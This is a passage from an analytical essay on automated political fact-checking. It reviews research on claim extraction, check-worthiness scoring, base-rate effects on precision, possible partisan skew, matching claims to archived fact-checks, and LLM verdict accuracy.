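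The refusals make sense in principle, but the evidence for them is weaker. When Metropolitansky and Larson removed the disambiguation stage, coverage fell to 0.76 and entailment fell by less than a point, but the share of claims that kept their context didn't change significantly. Most of these scores come from an LLM judge. The researchers checked samples by hand and mostly agreed with it, but they disputed 5 of 80 entailment judgements, so differences of a point or less are too small to rely on.

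Political speech would be a harder test than Copilot's tidy sentences because politicians may be vague on purpose. The researchers list it as future work. Claimify would presumably reject more sentences as ambiguous, so a speaker who never says who "they" are would face fewer checks than one who gives names and dates. The system's owner should therefore keep a list of rejected sentences by speaker and have staff read some of them. Claimify can also pass a sentence that has no ambiguous words but lacks information needed to check it, such as "The unemployment rate decreased in California", whose truth depends on an unstated time period.

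### One sentence, two verdicts

Some choices in extraction have no right answer. In an invented example, an opposition politician says, "Since the minister's brother-in-law joined its board, Northgate has had £6 million from the health service, twice what any rival got." The sentence contains a number, a comparison and an insinuation.

| Extracted claim | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The minister's brother-in-law joined Northgate's board in March 2024. | The company register gives this date. | True |
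| The health service has paid Northgate £6 million since then. | Payment records show £6 million. | True |
| No rival received more than half as much in that period. | The next largest payment was £3 million. | True |
| Northgate got the money because of the family connection. | The previous government agreed the contract and the payments in 2022. | False |

The politician's statement is true under a literal extraction, which covers only the first three rows, but misleading under one that also includes the implied meaning in the fourth row.

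There is a good case for the literal version, because the politician never said the connection won the contract. A checker who adds that accusation and then rates it false could be accused of inventing it. Different checkers will also find different hints, perhaps depending on their politics. But the only reason to mention the brother-in-law is to suggest favouritism, and a "true" rating would help to spread that suggestion. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods in fact-checking, notes that splitting a statement can preserve its truth but lose what it implies. Here, the three rows are all true but leave out the suggestion of favouritism.

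Software would struggle to add the fourth row by itself. A research dataset called ClaimDecomp does include implied sub-claims, but *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2026) explains that its makers worked from PolitiFact's finished articles. They therefore already knew what the checkers had found. A live system has to infer what the speaker is implying before anyone has looked at the contract. It seems best for the software to extract the literal claims and suggest implied ones under a separate label, and for a person to decide whether each suggestion is fair. Fact-checkers can then report that the figures are right but the implication is wrong, which is more useful than a single rating for the whole statement.

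### Whether splitting helps

Splitting a statement into claims can go wrong even when the statement contains no insinuation. *Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) sorts the errors into four kinds: leaving out context, creating vague claims, splitting too finely, and changing the meaning. Asking the LLM to look for these errors and redo its work improved the final verdicts in all the paper's tests. The gain was as large as nine percentage points on chatbot answers but only about half a point on political claims from PolitiFact.

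Simple rules can catch some omissions. *CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026) requires every name, number and date in the original sentence to appear in at least one extracted claim, because losing one can reverse a verdict. Each claim also needs its own check. If a sentence about Albert Einstein yields one claim with his name and another that begins "He received the Nobel Prize", the rule is met, but the second claim doesn't identify "he". *CREDENCE* also allows the LLM only one attempt to repair its output, since a repair can introduce new errors.

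Whether splitting improves verdicts depends partly on the verifier, the model that compares a claim with the evidence. A simplified version of the formula that Hu and colleagues propose says that splitting helps when

accuracy on the parts × (1 − E) > accuracy on the whole × (1 − e)

where e is the loss from errors in one search for evidence and E is the larger loss from splitting the claim and searching for every part. With invented numbers, take e as 5% and E as 20%. A weak verifier that is 60% accurate on whole claims and 80% accurate on parts gains from splitting, because 0.64 is more than 0.57. A strong one that is 85% accurate on whole claims and 90% on parts loses, because 0.72 is less than 0.81. The experiments showed this pattern on claims from Wikipedia. With a weak verifier, the best splitting method raised balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on supported and unsupported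 claims, from 54.8% to 56.9%. With a stronger verifier, every method lowered it, from 80.0% to between 71.1% and 76.8%.

Other results are just as mixed. *MiniCheck* (2024) found that splitting claims brought no consistent benefit and took two to four times as much computation. For claims involving numbers, *QuanTemp* (2024) found that splitting raised macro F1 by 31.6%, whereas *Think Right, Not More* (2025) found that it made verdicts worse, mainly because some sub-questions led the model away from the central facts.

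Akhter and colleagues offer a partial explanation for the conflict. They split 399 rumours from Twitter into 1,169 parts, and annotators labelled whether each part was true and marked the evidence for it. Splitting raised macro F1 from 0.56 to 0.63 when the model received each part with its own evidence and the human label, but lowered it to 0.55 when the model received the matching evidence without the labels. When the model received the same block of evidence for every part, the gain was too small to be statistically significant. On a second dataset, where the model had neither matching evidence nor labels, splitting lowered the score from 0.76 to 0.69. The researchers conclude that splitting needs well-matched evidence, but their results suggest that the labels matter at least as much.

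Developers can improve results by training the model that splits statements into claims to suit the model that verifies them. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) trained a splitter this way, and Tran and colleagues report that macro F1 improved by up to 6.24 points. The trained system still sometimes failed to split a complex statement and accepted it when the evidence supported only part of it.

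Today's models are much stronger than the verifiers in most of these tests, so splitting probably improves accuracy less now than it did in 2024. It still helps human checkers see which part of a statement is wrong and readers see what the verdict covers. But each part can lose the meaning it had in the full sentence. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) proposes using the parts to structure the search for evidence, then testing whether that evidence supports the whole claim. For the Northgate sentence, this would at least give the model the brother-in-law and the £6 million together again.

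## Deciding which claims to flag for checking

After extraction, a newsroom still has far more claims than its staff can research, so a model scores them for check-worthiness. The score predicts whether a particular group of people would have called a claim worth checking, so it depends on who those people were and what they were asked. *Exploring Multidimensional Checkworthiness* (2024) describes this judgement as "multi-faceted, subjective, and even personal".

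### ClaimBuster's labels

ClaimBuster's developers called a factual sentence check-worthy if the general public would want to know whether it was true. Annotators saw one debate sentence at a time and labeled it non-factual, unimportant or check-worthy. They could open the four preceding sentences for context, but did so only about 14% of the time.

In the project Arslan and colleagues describe, annotators first practised on 40 sentences with explained answers. After that, about one sentence in ten was a hidden test already labelled by three experts. The project relied on the 101 of 405 annotators who did best on these tests, 86 of whom were students. A sentence received its final label once a majority, including at least two of these annotators, had chosen it. Annotators evidently found it harder to decide whether a factual claim was important than to recognise one. Two labels were enough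 for 64% of the non-factual sentences but only 35% of the unimportant claims, and the most common mistake on the hidden tests was to call an unimportant claim check-worthy.

*Toward Automated Fact-Checking* (2017), a poster about the system, shows how the classifier turns a sentence into numbers. For "I was in a state where my legislature was 87 percent Democrat", the features include a quantity and a nearly neutral sentiment score. A support vector machine, a standard type of classifier, uses these numbers to learn a boundary between the labelled categories. The system gives each new sentence a score from 0 to 1.

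*Checkworthiness in Automatic Claim Detection Models* (Allein and Moens, 2020) lists a precision of 72% and a recall of 67% for ClaimBuster on check-worthy sentences. ClaimBuster found a similar share of the sentences that professional fact-checkers chose from a Republican debate in August 2015. CNN, FactCheck.org and PolitiFact checked 38 sentences, and Poynter (2015) reported that ClaimBuster's top 250 included 27 of them, which leaves out 11.

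Allein and Moens object that the project defined check-worthiness by the public's interest but chose annotators because they agreed with three experts. Several datasets instead copy the choices of working fact-checkers, but those choices vary widely. When nine news and fact-checking organisations covered the same four debates in 2016, only one of 880 sentences was picked by all nine. FactCheck.org asks speakers for their evidence and drops a claim if the evidence is good, so a model trained on its published checks learns to treat many important, accurate claims as not worth checking.

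### Full Fact's claim types

In *Towards Automated Factchecking* (2018), Konstantinovskiy, Price and colleagues asked annotators only what type of statement each sentence was, and left decisions about importance and topic to fact-checkers. The team, from Full Fact and two British universities, argued that importance depends on context and keeps changing. Claims about the EU, for example, mattered much more in Britain after the 2016 referendum. Even sorting claims by topic can be political, because some people see drugs as a matter of crime and others as one of health.

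| Type | Example | Treated as a claim? |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity, past or present | "Free schools are outperforming state schools." | Yes |
| Correlation or causation | "Tetanus vaccine causes infertility." | Yes |
| Current law or rule | Who may claim a certain benefit | Yes |
| Prediction | A forecast of cuts to school funding | Yes |
| Other type of claim | "He has advocated for a junk food tax." | No |
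| Personal experience | "I can't save for a deposit." | No |
| Not a claim | "What do you think?" | No |

Eighty volunteers, recruited through Full Fact's newsletter, labelled 6,304 sentences from the subtitles of British political programmes. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.46 for the seven types and 0.53 for the two-way split in the table. A narrower version that counted only quantities as claims reached 0.70, but the researchers rejected it because fact-checkers were more worried about missing claims.

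An alpha of 0.53 is barely higher than the 0.42 to 0.52 that the *ViClaim* annotators reached when they did have to judge check-worthiness. Annotators who decided whether a professional should check each claim in a set of Covid tweets did better, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.70, according to *Claim Check-Worthiness Detection* (Majer and Šnajder, 2024). Leaving out importance therefore doesn't guarantee more consistent labels. ClaimBuster's consistency is hard to compare because its developers reported no such coefficient.

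The treatment of "other" claims also reintroduced importance as a criterion. The researchers counted these as non-claims partly because annotators often confused them with sentences that contained no claim, and partly because Full Fact seldom writes about them. One of ClaimBuster's examples of a check-worthy sentence is "My opponent opposed the missile defenses." Full Fact's annotators would probably have labelled it "other", and their model would have learned to treat it as a non-claim.

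The better argument for the scheme is accountability. If software only finds claims and a named editor decides which ones matter, a politician who feels singled out can ask that editor for reasons. However, editors have more to read, since many checkable claims are trivial. Full Fact's current tools use both claim types and check-worthiness scores.

Konstantinovskiy and colleagues' classifier had an F1 of 0.83, against 0.79 for their best version of ClaimBuster's method. The main gain was in recall, 80% against 75%. Both methods used Full Fact's labels, so the result shows that the newer way of representing sentences worked better, but it doesn't show which labels are better. In four live sessions, the model also caught every claim that staff highlighted by hand, but the screen already showed the model's choices in bold, which may have influenced what staff highlighted. Full Fact still had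 people watch the whole programme, which was sensible.

### Trained models and prompted ones

Newsrooms can now either fine-tune a small language model (train it further on labelled sentences) or describe check-worthiness to an LLM and ask whether a claim qualifies. *MultiCW* (Hyben, Kula et al., 2026) compares the two approaches on 123,722 samples in 16 languages. It counts a claim as check-worthy if it has implications for society, is controversial, could influence people's opinions or behaviour, or comes from an influential source. Opinions, trivia and common knowledge don't qualify. The samples are split evenly between check-worthy and not check-worthy, and between formal text and informal text such as social media posts.

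The researchers fine-tuned three models and tested 15 LLMs without any training on the task. They also tested the fine-tuned models, but not the LLMs, on 27,761 samples in four other languages.

| Model | Accuracy, all | Formal text | Informal text | Four new languages |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| mDeBERTa, fine-tuned | 92% | 97% | 88% | 87% |
| XLM-R, fine-tuned | 92% | 97% | 87% | 81% |
| LESA, fine-tuned | 79% | 88% | 70% | 73% |
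| Nemotron-4 340B, the best LLM | 79% | – | – | – |

Hyben and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning is still crucial, but their dataset probably exaggerates its advantage. Their sources had no formal samples that weren't check-worthy, so they took all of these from Wikipedia, while the formal check-worthy samples came largely from fact-checking articles. A fine-tuned model could therefore score well by learning to tell an encyclopedia from a fact-check. Similarly, the sources had no informal samples that weren't check-worthy in 11 of the 16 languages, so the researchers used machine translations from English. The fine-tuned models were 96 to 98% accurate in Portuguese, French and German, which are among those 11 languages, but only 80 to 81% accurate in Arabic, which had its own examples. The researchers attribute the difference to how languages express claims, but it could also arise if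 the models had learned to recognise translated text.

An LLM that has had no access to the training data can't learn such shortcuts. The tested LLMs, which include GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are also old by now, so the 13-point gap is a poor guide to what a newsroom should buy today. The results for different prompts will probably stay relevant longer. A prompt that made the model reason through the criteria raised Claude 3.5 Haiku's accuracy from 59% to 75% but lowered GPT-4.1's from 73% to 65%.

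Majer and Šnajder tested prompts more systematically, using the guidelines that human annotators had received for five datasets. They started with a bare question and added a short definition, then fuller explanations, then examples. On ClaimBuster's sentences, GPT-4 Turbo's F1 rose from 0.81 with the bare question to 0.93 with all the additions. On environmental claims by companies, it rose from 0.42 to 0.77 with the short definition, then fell to 0.60 with the full guidelines. On news about Covid, the bare question worked best. A newsroom can't assume that the guidelines it wrote for its staff will make a good prompt, so it needs to test them on a few hundred labelled sentences of its own.

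The score would probably be lower than 0.93 in live use. The test used only sentences on which ClaimBuster's three experts had agreed, so they were unusually clear. The sentences had also been public for years, and the researchers suspect the GPT models may have seen them in training. BERT, fine-tuned on the ClaimBuster data, scored 0.94.

Majer and Šnajder also ranked claims by the model's confidence in its answer. With GPT-4 Turbo, all of the top ten ClaimBuster sentences and nine of the top ten Covid tweets were check-worthy, although the ranking of the tweets was much worse further down. This may be good enough for staff who only have time to check ten claims.

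The CheckThat! competition included a check-worthiness task every year from 2018 to 2024, but Struß and colleagues do not list one among the 2026 tasks. The most recent results are in Hasanain, Suwaileh and colleagues (2024), *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 1 on Check-Worthiness Estimation*. The best F1 for the check-worthy category was 0.80 in English, 0.73 in Dutch and 0.57 in Arabic. Li, Panchendrarajan and Zubiaga (2024, *FactFinders at CheckThat! 2024*) won the English task by fine-tuning Llama 2, a small open model, mostly on ClaimBuster's debate sentences. The English test had only 341 sentences, 88 of them check-worthy, and they came from the same kind of debate as the training sentences.

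The Arabic test was harder because it used tweets about the war in Gaza, which began after most of the training data was collected. In *IAI Group at CheckThat! 2024* (2024), the winning team reported a significant drop from its earlier trials and suspected that its model had adapted too closely to the older data. But the share of check-worthy tweets had also fallen, from 75% in the trial set to 36% in the final test, which lowers F1 even if the model's error rates stay the same. A program that flagged every tweet in the final test would have scored 0.53, slightly below the winner.

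*TRILOGUE* (2026), a more recent benchmark, covers spoken conversations in English, Russian and Kazakh. Fine-tuned mDeBERTa reached a macro F1 of 0.87. A far simpler program based on word frequencies reached 0.83, so much of the task seems to depend on vocabulary.

Claim detection still works poorly on vague political speech. In *RAVE*, Li and Zubiaga (2025) asked GPT-4o which sentences in a set of American political speeches were verifiable, regardless of their importance. Every sentence it marked was verifiable, but it found only half of the verifiable sentences. Adding web search results raised recall to 53%. Most of the sentences it missed were broad statements without names or dates, such as a boast about repairing roads and bridges "all across the state". On Covid tweets, which tend to be more specific, recall was above 80%.

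### When few sentences deserve a check

The share of check-worthy sentences affects flagging even more than it affects verdicts, because so little of what people say needs checking. Suppose 200 of 10,000 sentences need checking. A system with a recall of 85% and a false positive rate of 5% would correctly flag 170 sentences and wrongly flag 490, so about 74% of its flags would be wrong.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
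|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Deserve checking | 170 | 30 | 200 |
| Do not | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 660 | 9,340 | 10,000 |

The system finds 170 of the 200 sentences that need checking, but also flags 490 that don't. Its precision is 170/660, or 26%. On a balanced test set of 5,000 sentences of each kind, the same system would flag 4,250 correctly and 250 wrongly, for a precision of 94%. A supplier could truthfully advertise the 94% even though about three in four of the newsroom's flags would be useless. If a checker needs 20 seconds to dismiss a bad flag, the 490 take almost three hours.

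The 2% in this example is lower than the share in most research datasets, but some come close. Allein and Moens describe one set of political transcripts in which 282 of 8,946 sentences were check-worthy (3.2%) and another with 967 of 15,735 (6.1%). The system's precision would be 36% on the first and 53% on the second. On ClaimBuster's data, where 24% of sentences are check-worthy, it would be 84%. All three sets consist mainly of American political debates and speeches. The first two shares are much smaller largely because they are based on the choices of professional fact-checkers, who are far more selective than ClaimBuster's annotators.

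*MultiCW* deliberately balances sentences that deserve checking with sentences that don't. Hyben and colleagues argue that this separates a model's ability from the quirks of the dataset's sources, which is reasonable when the aim is to compare models. A buyer has to adjust the result for the share of sentences that deserve checking in their own material. If mDeBERTa's error rate of about 8% is the same for both categories, and 2% of sentences deserve checking, only about 20% of the sentences it flags would be worth checking.

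The system in the table would have to cut its false positive rate from 5% to 1.7%, without losing recall, for half of its flags to be useful. The usual alternative is to rank sentences, which works better for a morning list than for a live debate. Konstantinovskiy and colleagues point out that nobody can know which sentences will rank highest until the programme ends, so a live system needs a fixed cut-off.

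The 30 missed sentences are harder to deal with because they are scattered among 9,340 that nobody reads. A random sample of 1,000 unflagged sentences would contain only about three of them. It takes less work to check whether the system flagged the claims that staff and rival fact-checkers found by other means. This gives a newsroom a rough idea of the system's recall, but it won't uncover claims that everyone missed.

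### Selecting by harm

Public interest is only one possible standard. Full Fact (2025) says its staff can review only "a tiny fraction" of the day's material, and they put the claims with the most potential to harm people's lives first. Full Fact's *How we fact check* lists some signs of that potential: many people have shared the claim online, newspapers or broadcasters have featured it prominently, or a party's candidates keep repeating it. The charity takes its core topics from those that regularly top the Ipsos index of the British public's concerns, including crime, immigration, health and education.

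*Fact-checking what matters* (Cunliffe-Jones, 2026) proposes a more formal method, which fact-checkers in Europe, Africa and the Middle East have tried since 2024. The method uses earlier research on the effects of false information to forecast the harm a particular claim could do, both immediately and as similar claims accumulate.

Potential harm is a good reason to check one claim before another. A false cancer cure with a million views deserves attention before a minister's slip about trade figures, even if the slip interests political reporters more. But a harm score is a prediction, and it can depend on political values. Suppose one party falsely says asylum seekers get free cars, and another falsely says the government plans to abolish the state pension. The first claim might provoke attacks on asylum seekers, and the second might frighten millions of old people. Careful people will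 disagree about which is worse, but an LLM that scores harm has to rank them. Full Fact's automated estimate also counts how wrong a claim looks, so a factual error by the model can change the ranking too.

A newsroom that uses such scores should keep the components separate. An editor can then see whether a claim ranked high because many people had seen it, which is easy to verify, or because a model expected it to cause hatred, a prediction that is harder to check.

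### Where political skew can enter

Which claims are flagged depends first on which sources are monitored. Duke University's first ClaimBuster alerts came from CNN transcripts, so a politician who avoided CNN was less likely to appear in them. A system that covers parliament and the BBC but not podcasts will miss more claims from parties that campaign on podcasts. Monitoring can also flag governing parties more often than the opposition, because ministers speak in more of the places that newsrooms record. Giving extra weight to influential speakers, as the *MultiCW* definition does, has the same effect. Checking governments more often may be good journalism, since their claims matter more, but it will make the totals for each party unequal.

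A model can also learn a speaker's habits from its training data. In a dataset from the 2019 CheckThat! competition, Allein and Moens found that Donald Trump spoke 44% of the sentences and accounted for 69% of those labelled check-worthy. FactCheck.org had picked 3.8% of Trump's sentences and 2.4% of Hillary Clinton's. Trump may well have made more doubtful claims, but a model trained on this data can learn to treat his favourite words and subjects as signs of a check-worthy claim, and then flag other politicians who sound similar. To stay impartial, Full Fact refused to let its 2018 model use the speaker's identity. That prevents the most direct form of the problem, but if word frequencies alone can account for most of a model's performance, as they did in *TRILOGUE*, a party's vocabulary can serve as a proxy for its name.

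The annotators' politics may matter too. ClaimBuster relied mainly on students and Full Fact on readers of its newsletter, and neither paper reports the annotators' political views. Arslan and colleagues counted the labels by party and found that Democratic candidates had the most check-worthy sentences and Republicans the most non-factual ones. This could reflect how the candidates spoke, how the annotators saw them, or who spoke more. The definition of "check-worthy" can also bring in judgement. *When Hate Meets Facts* (2026), which uses LLMs to help label hateful messages, adopts ClaimBuster's categories but includes hoaxes and "provably false claims" in its description of what is check-worthy. Annotators who follow that description will partly be labelling what they believe to be false.

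The Arabic results suggest that models also do worse on subjects missing from their training data. A party that campaigns on a new issue may therefore have fewer of its claims flagged than rivals that campaign on familiar ones. The same may be true of a party whose politicians speak in generalities, if GPT-4o's results on political speeches are typical.

When staff can read fewer flagged sentences, a small bias in the scores skews what they see more, so newsrooms with the fewest staff are the most exposed. Suppose the scores for two parties' sentences have the same bell-shaped spread, but party A's average is a fifth of a standard deviation higher than party B's. If staff read every sentence that scores above B's average, they see 58% of A's sentences and 50% of B's, a ratio of 1.2. If they read only sentences that score high enough to be in B's top 1%, they see 1.7% of A's sentences and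 1% of B's, a ratio of 1.7.

No published study seems to have measured whether a flagging system misses, or needlessly flags, one party's claims more often than another's. *Is Fact-Checking Politically Neutral?* (2023) and Greene and colleagues' study of PolitiFact's choices both examine how human fact-checkers select statements, so neither can establish how a model behaves. For now, claims that machine flagging is politically neutral or biased are based on how these systems work, not on measured errors.

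The amount of labelling required may be part of the reason. If 2% of sentences deserve checking, finding 100 such sentences from each party means labelling about 5,000 sentences per party. With recall of around 85%, the gap in recall between the parties would still have to be about ten percentage points to stand out clearly from chance. A developer could start with the ClaimBuster dataset, which records each speaker's party and already has more than 5,000 sentences labelled check-worthy. Running a model on debates it hasn't trained on and comparing its errors for Democrats and Republicans would take an afternoon. This would treat the annotators' labels as correct, even if they were biased. A newsroom would still need a politically mixed panel to label a sample of its own material, without seeing the speakers' names or the model's scores.

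## Reaching a verdict from earlier fact-checks or new evidence

Once the software has flagged a claim, a person or a model can either reuse the verdict of an earlier fact-check or search for evidence and reach a new verdict. *ClaimCheck* (Putta, Devasier and Li, 2025) describes a system that does both.

### Matching a claim to an earlier fact-check

Magomere, La Malfa and colleagues (2025), in *When Claims Evolve*, treat claim matching as a ranking problem, in which the system orders archived claims by how similar their vectors are to the new claim's. Usually, a fast model produces a shortlist, and a slower, more accurate model called a reranker puts it in order. To reuse a verdict without human review, the system also needs a similarity threshold above which it treats two claims as the same.

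*FACTors* (2025), a dataset of English-language fact-checks, shows one way to set the similarity threshold for matching claims. The researchers labelled 1,000 pairs of claims by hand and looked for the similarity above which 95% of the pairs were real matches. It was 0.88, on a scale where 1 means identical. But they sampled evenly across similarities from 0.75 upwards. In the full dataset, pairs at 0.89 are probably much more common than pairs at 0.99, so the share of real matches above the threshold may well be lower than 95%.

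A lower similarity threshold finds more repeated claims but also produces more false matches. This trade-off was particularly hard for systems that only compared words, because people seldom repeat a claim in the same words. In *That is a Known Lie* (2020), an early paper on the task, only 27% of PolitiFact's matching pairs had a word-based similarity above 0.25. Comparing vectors works better for reworded claims but often misses small changes that matter.

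As an invented example, suppose an archive contains the claim "Unemployment fell by 200,000 in 2024", with the verdict "false" because the real fall was 20,000.

| New statement | Relation to the archived claim | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "By the end of 2024, 200,000 fewer people were out of work than at the start." | Same claim, reworded | False |
| "Unemployment fell by 20,000 in 2024." | Different number | True |
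| "Unemployment fell by 200,000 in 2023." | Different year | Needs its own check |
| "It's a myth that unemployment fell by 200,000 in 2024." | Denial of the claim | True |

A similarity threshold would probably accept all four as matches and label them all false. *RAGShield* (2026), a paper on altered figures in government documents, explains that a vector mostly records a text's topic, which stays the same when "$15,000" is changed to "$65,000". The paper's remedy is to extract the numbers and compare them directly. A claim matcher can do the same with units, places and periods, and reuse a verdict only if they all match.

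A system that reuses verdicts from earlier fact-checks needs a separate step to detect denials. Magomere and colleagues count "Covid-19 is not as deadly as the seasonal flu" as a match for the same sentence without "not", because the same fact-check helps with both. That is sensible if a person then reads the fact-check, but a program that copies the verdict would apply it to the opposite claim and label people who correct a rumour as people who spread it. The researchers also treat "a Harvard study" and "an Oxford study" as interchangeable, which is fine for finding the right article but not for deciding whether the study exists.

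Their experiments measured how far such edits push the right fact-check down the ranking. Putting a claim in capitals lowered one model's mean average precision by 35 points. This score is highest when the right fact-checks are at the top. Adding a negation lowered another model's score by 27 points. A newer model built from an LLM lost at most 3 points on any edit in the same dataset, but it needs more computing power. A good reranker recovered some of the loss for the weaker models, but it couldn't recover fact-checks that were missing from the shortlist.

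Archives also contain few "true" verdicts. According to *Fact-check?* (2026), professional fact-checkers gave that verdict to only 8.0% of the 118,112 claims in *FACTors*. When a matcher makes a wrong match, it will therefore nearly always label the claim false. The politicians most at risk are those who quote the correct figure on a subject where someone else got it wrong.

### One wrong entry, copied many times

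Even a perfect match does harm if the stored judgement is wrong. Meta, which owns Facebook, keeps Media Matching Service banks. After a reviewer decides that an image breaks a rule, the company can turn the image into a string of data called a hash and store it in a bank. Software then finds other copies and can delete them automatically. Meta uses the banks to enforce Facebook's rules, not to rate claims, but they reuse old decisions as claim matching does.

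The Oversight Board reviews Meta's moderation decisions. Its *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) describes the effects of one mistaken entry in an image bank. In September 2020, during protests that followed a police killing, a user in Colombia posted a cartoon of the national police crest in which officers beat a figure on the ground. A reviewer mistakenly added the image to a bank meant for criminal organisations, and the software removed the cartoon in January 2022, 16 months after the user posted it. The user appealed, but Meta upheld the removal, saying the cartoon broke a different rule. Meta later admitted that this decision was also wrong.

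The software removed other copies too. Users appealed 215 removals and won 210 of the appeals, yet the image stayed in the bank. The successful appeals triggered an alert to Meta's engineers, but a month later nobody had acted on it. Meta corrected the entry only after the Board took the case. Meta also barred the Board from publishing the total number of removals.

Meta told the Board that two reviewers must agree before an image enters this kind of bank, so checking new entries is evidently not enough. A newsroom that reuses verdicts should record which archive entry each one came from, so that a correction reaches every copy. It could also suspend an entry after, say, five successful appeals. In the Colombian case, that would have suspended the entry long before the 210th successful appeal. Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* describes early tests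 of a "hygiene sweep" that uses appeals to look for patterns in mistaken removals.

A fact-check that was correct when published can later become wrong. "Unemployment is at a record low" may be true in March and false in September, so some stored verdicts need an expiry date.

### Searching for evidence and judging it

When no earlier fact-check fits the claim, the system has to find new evidence. In a later version of ClaimCheck by Putta and colleagues, a language model plans the search queries, then retrieves and summarises web pages. It combines the evidence, searches again if necessary, and rates the claim.

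The model that rates a claim needs more detailed instructions than "Is this true?". *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) prints one such set. The model may call a claim supported only if the evidence covers all of it. It must convert units before comparing quantities, and check the speaker, words and date of a quotation separately. If sources conflict, it must report the conflict, and it can't favor a passage over a source that disagrees just because the passage appears several times. This last rule matters for news because dozens of sites may carry the same agency story.

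Systems that search the web for evidence are hard to test because the answer is often already online. *Complex Claim Verification with Evidence Retrieved in the Wild* (2023) points out that an unrestricted search may find an article by fact-checkers about the claim being tested. The system can then copy their verdict and score well, so its score is a poor measure of how it would handle a claim that nobody has checked. Researchers can block fact-checking sites or exclude pages published after the claim, but not all do.

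### Fifteen chatbots and PolitiFact's ratings

In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) asked 15 LLMs to predict which of PolitiFact's six ratings a claim had received. Their main comparison covers 6,137 claims from 2007 to 2024.

| What the model had | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| Standard model, no help | About 0.1 to 0.3 |
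| Built-in reasoning | Up by 0.06 on average where it helped; sometimes down |
| Web search, GPT-4o | Up by 0.50 |
| Web search, GPT-4o mini | Up by 0.35 |
| Web search, Gemini 2.0 models | Lower than without search |
| Summaries of PolitiFact articles | Up by 233% on average |

Random guessing among six equally common ratings would score about 0.17, so the worst unaided models did no better than chance. The six-point scale explains some of this, since a fact-checker from another organisation would also lose points on it. The difference between the two companies' search tools is harder to excuse. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave a link in only 14 of its answers, while GPT-4o's search version gave one in 64%.

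Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that the best set-up's score rose from 0.27 to 0.90, a 233% gain that made the headlines of the study's own publicity. The researchers had GPT-3.5 summarise 24,451 PolitiFact articles, ending each summary with PolitiFact's verdict. They then gave each model the three, six or nine summaries most similar to the claim. The system searched using the claim exactly as PolitiFact had published it, and the article about that claim was among the top six results 98% of the time.

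The models were therefore nearly always given the answer, so the gain largely measures how well they picked the right summary and copied its rating. DeVerna and colleagues conclude that LLMs are limited by their access to information, not by their reasoning, but this experiment can't show that because copying a rating takes very little reasoning. Deleting the verdicts wouldn't have been enough, because GPT-3.5 was instructed to focus on each article's main conclusion. A test of judgement would have to hide the matching article.

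The gains from web search have the same problem to a lesser degree. Without the summaries, GPT-4o's search version linked to PolitiFact's own article about the claim in 46% of its answers. (The sources it cited also leaned left.) The study does show that an LLM with a good archive can recognise a repeated claim and report the old verdict quite reliably, at least when the wording hasn't changed.

### Tests of newer models

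The models in that study, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-R1, are now old. Newer models do better on some tests but still have trouble with true claims.

*Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) uses GPT-5.4 mini to score how misleading posts are. As a check, the researchers ran it on 2,159 claims that PolitiFact had rated. Claims rated false averaged 0.92 and claims rated true averaged 0.66, so the model ranked the two groups correctly but still scored the true claims as rather misleading. The full-sized GPT-5.4 was only slightly better. There were only 67 true claims, and some may have been misleading despite being true. Still, the likely cause, as with matching, is that claims that attract fact-checkers are mostly false, so a model can do well on them by rating every claim as suspect. In this set, a program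 that always answered "false" would have been right 91% of the time, counting "mostly false" as false.

Chen, He and Li (2026), in *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants*, tried to teach LLMs professional habits by turning the news agency AFP's published guidelines into instructions that a model can consult while it searches and judges. Their main test used 491 claims from AVeriTeC, a dataset that draws on 50 fact-checking organisations and has four labels: supported, refuted, not enough evidence, and conflicting or cherry-picked evidence. The guidelines raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 70.8% to 74.8% and the newer DeepSeek-V4-Flash's from 73.9% to 76.9%. GPT-4o mini with the guidelines beat GPT-4o without them, at about 61% lower cost.

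DeepSeek's macro F1 was only 0.48, which suggests that it did much worse on the rarer labels. Comparing F1 scores between studies is risky because 0.48 with four labels may reflect more skill than 0.60 with two.

AVeriTeC came out in 2023, so recent models may have been trained on its claims or the fact-checks behind them. *VeriTaS* (2026) introduces a benchmark that regularly adds new claims to avoid this problem. Putta and colleagues' later system scored 76.4% on AVeriTeC with a very small model, Qwen3-4B. The set-ups differ, but this score is so close to DeepSeek's that the search method may matter more on this dataset than the choice of model.

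### Whether the search or the judgement fails

Most of the improvement from AFP's guidelines came from using them during the search. Chen and colleagues also note that earlier LLM systems were 54 to 73% accurate when they found their own evidence and over 81% accurate when people had selected it for them.

Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, found a similar gap. They tested systems on four datasets, ranging from random guessing to the top two entries in a 2025 competition. Replacing the retrieved evidence with the evidence that human annotators marked raised the accuracy of two Llama models by 14 to 22 percentage points.

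Bad evidence can make a model less accurate than no evidence. One of the datasets, ClimateCheck, pairs informal social media posts about the climate with scientific abstracts. The larger Llama model was 54% accurate when it saw only the post, but 35% accurate when it also saw abstracts found by keyword search. The researchers saw the same pattern with a leading commercial model. Posts and papers use different words for the same things, so the search returned abstracts that were off topic or otherwise irrelevant, and the models relied on them anyway.

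Results on one dataset were a poor guide to results on the next. The best system on a set of biomedical claims had a macro F1 of 0.70 there and 0.31 on ClimateCheck. A simple program that counted words and used no evidence scored 0.59 on ClimateCheck. It had probably picked up quirks in how the dataset's true and false posts were phrased, which is a reason to distrust the dataset. The human labels are questionable too. When two people relabelled a sample of the errors, their kappa was 0.55, and the researchers treat differences of less than about five points as noise. Llama 3.1 is also an old model. Even so, buyers should ask for results on claims like their own before trusting a leaderboard position.

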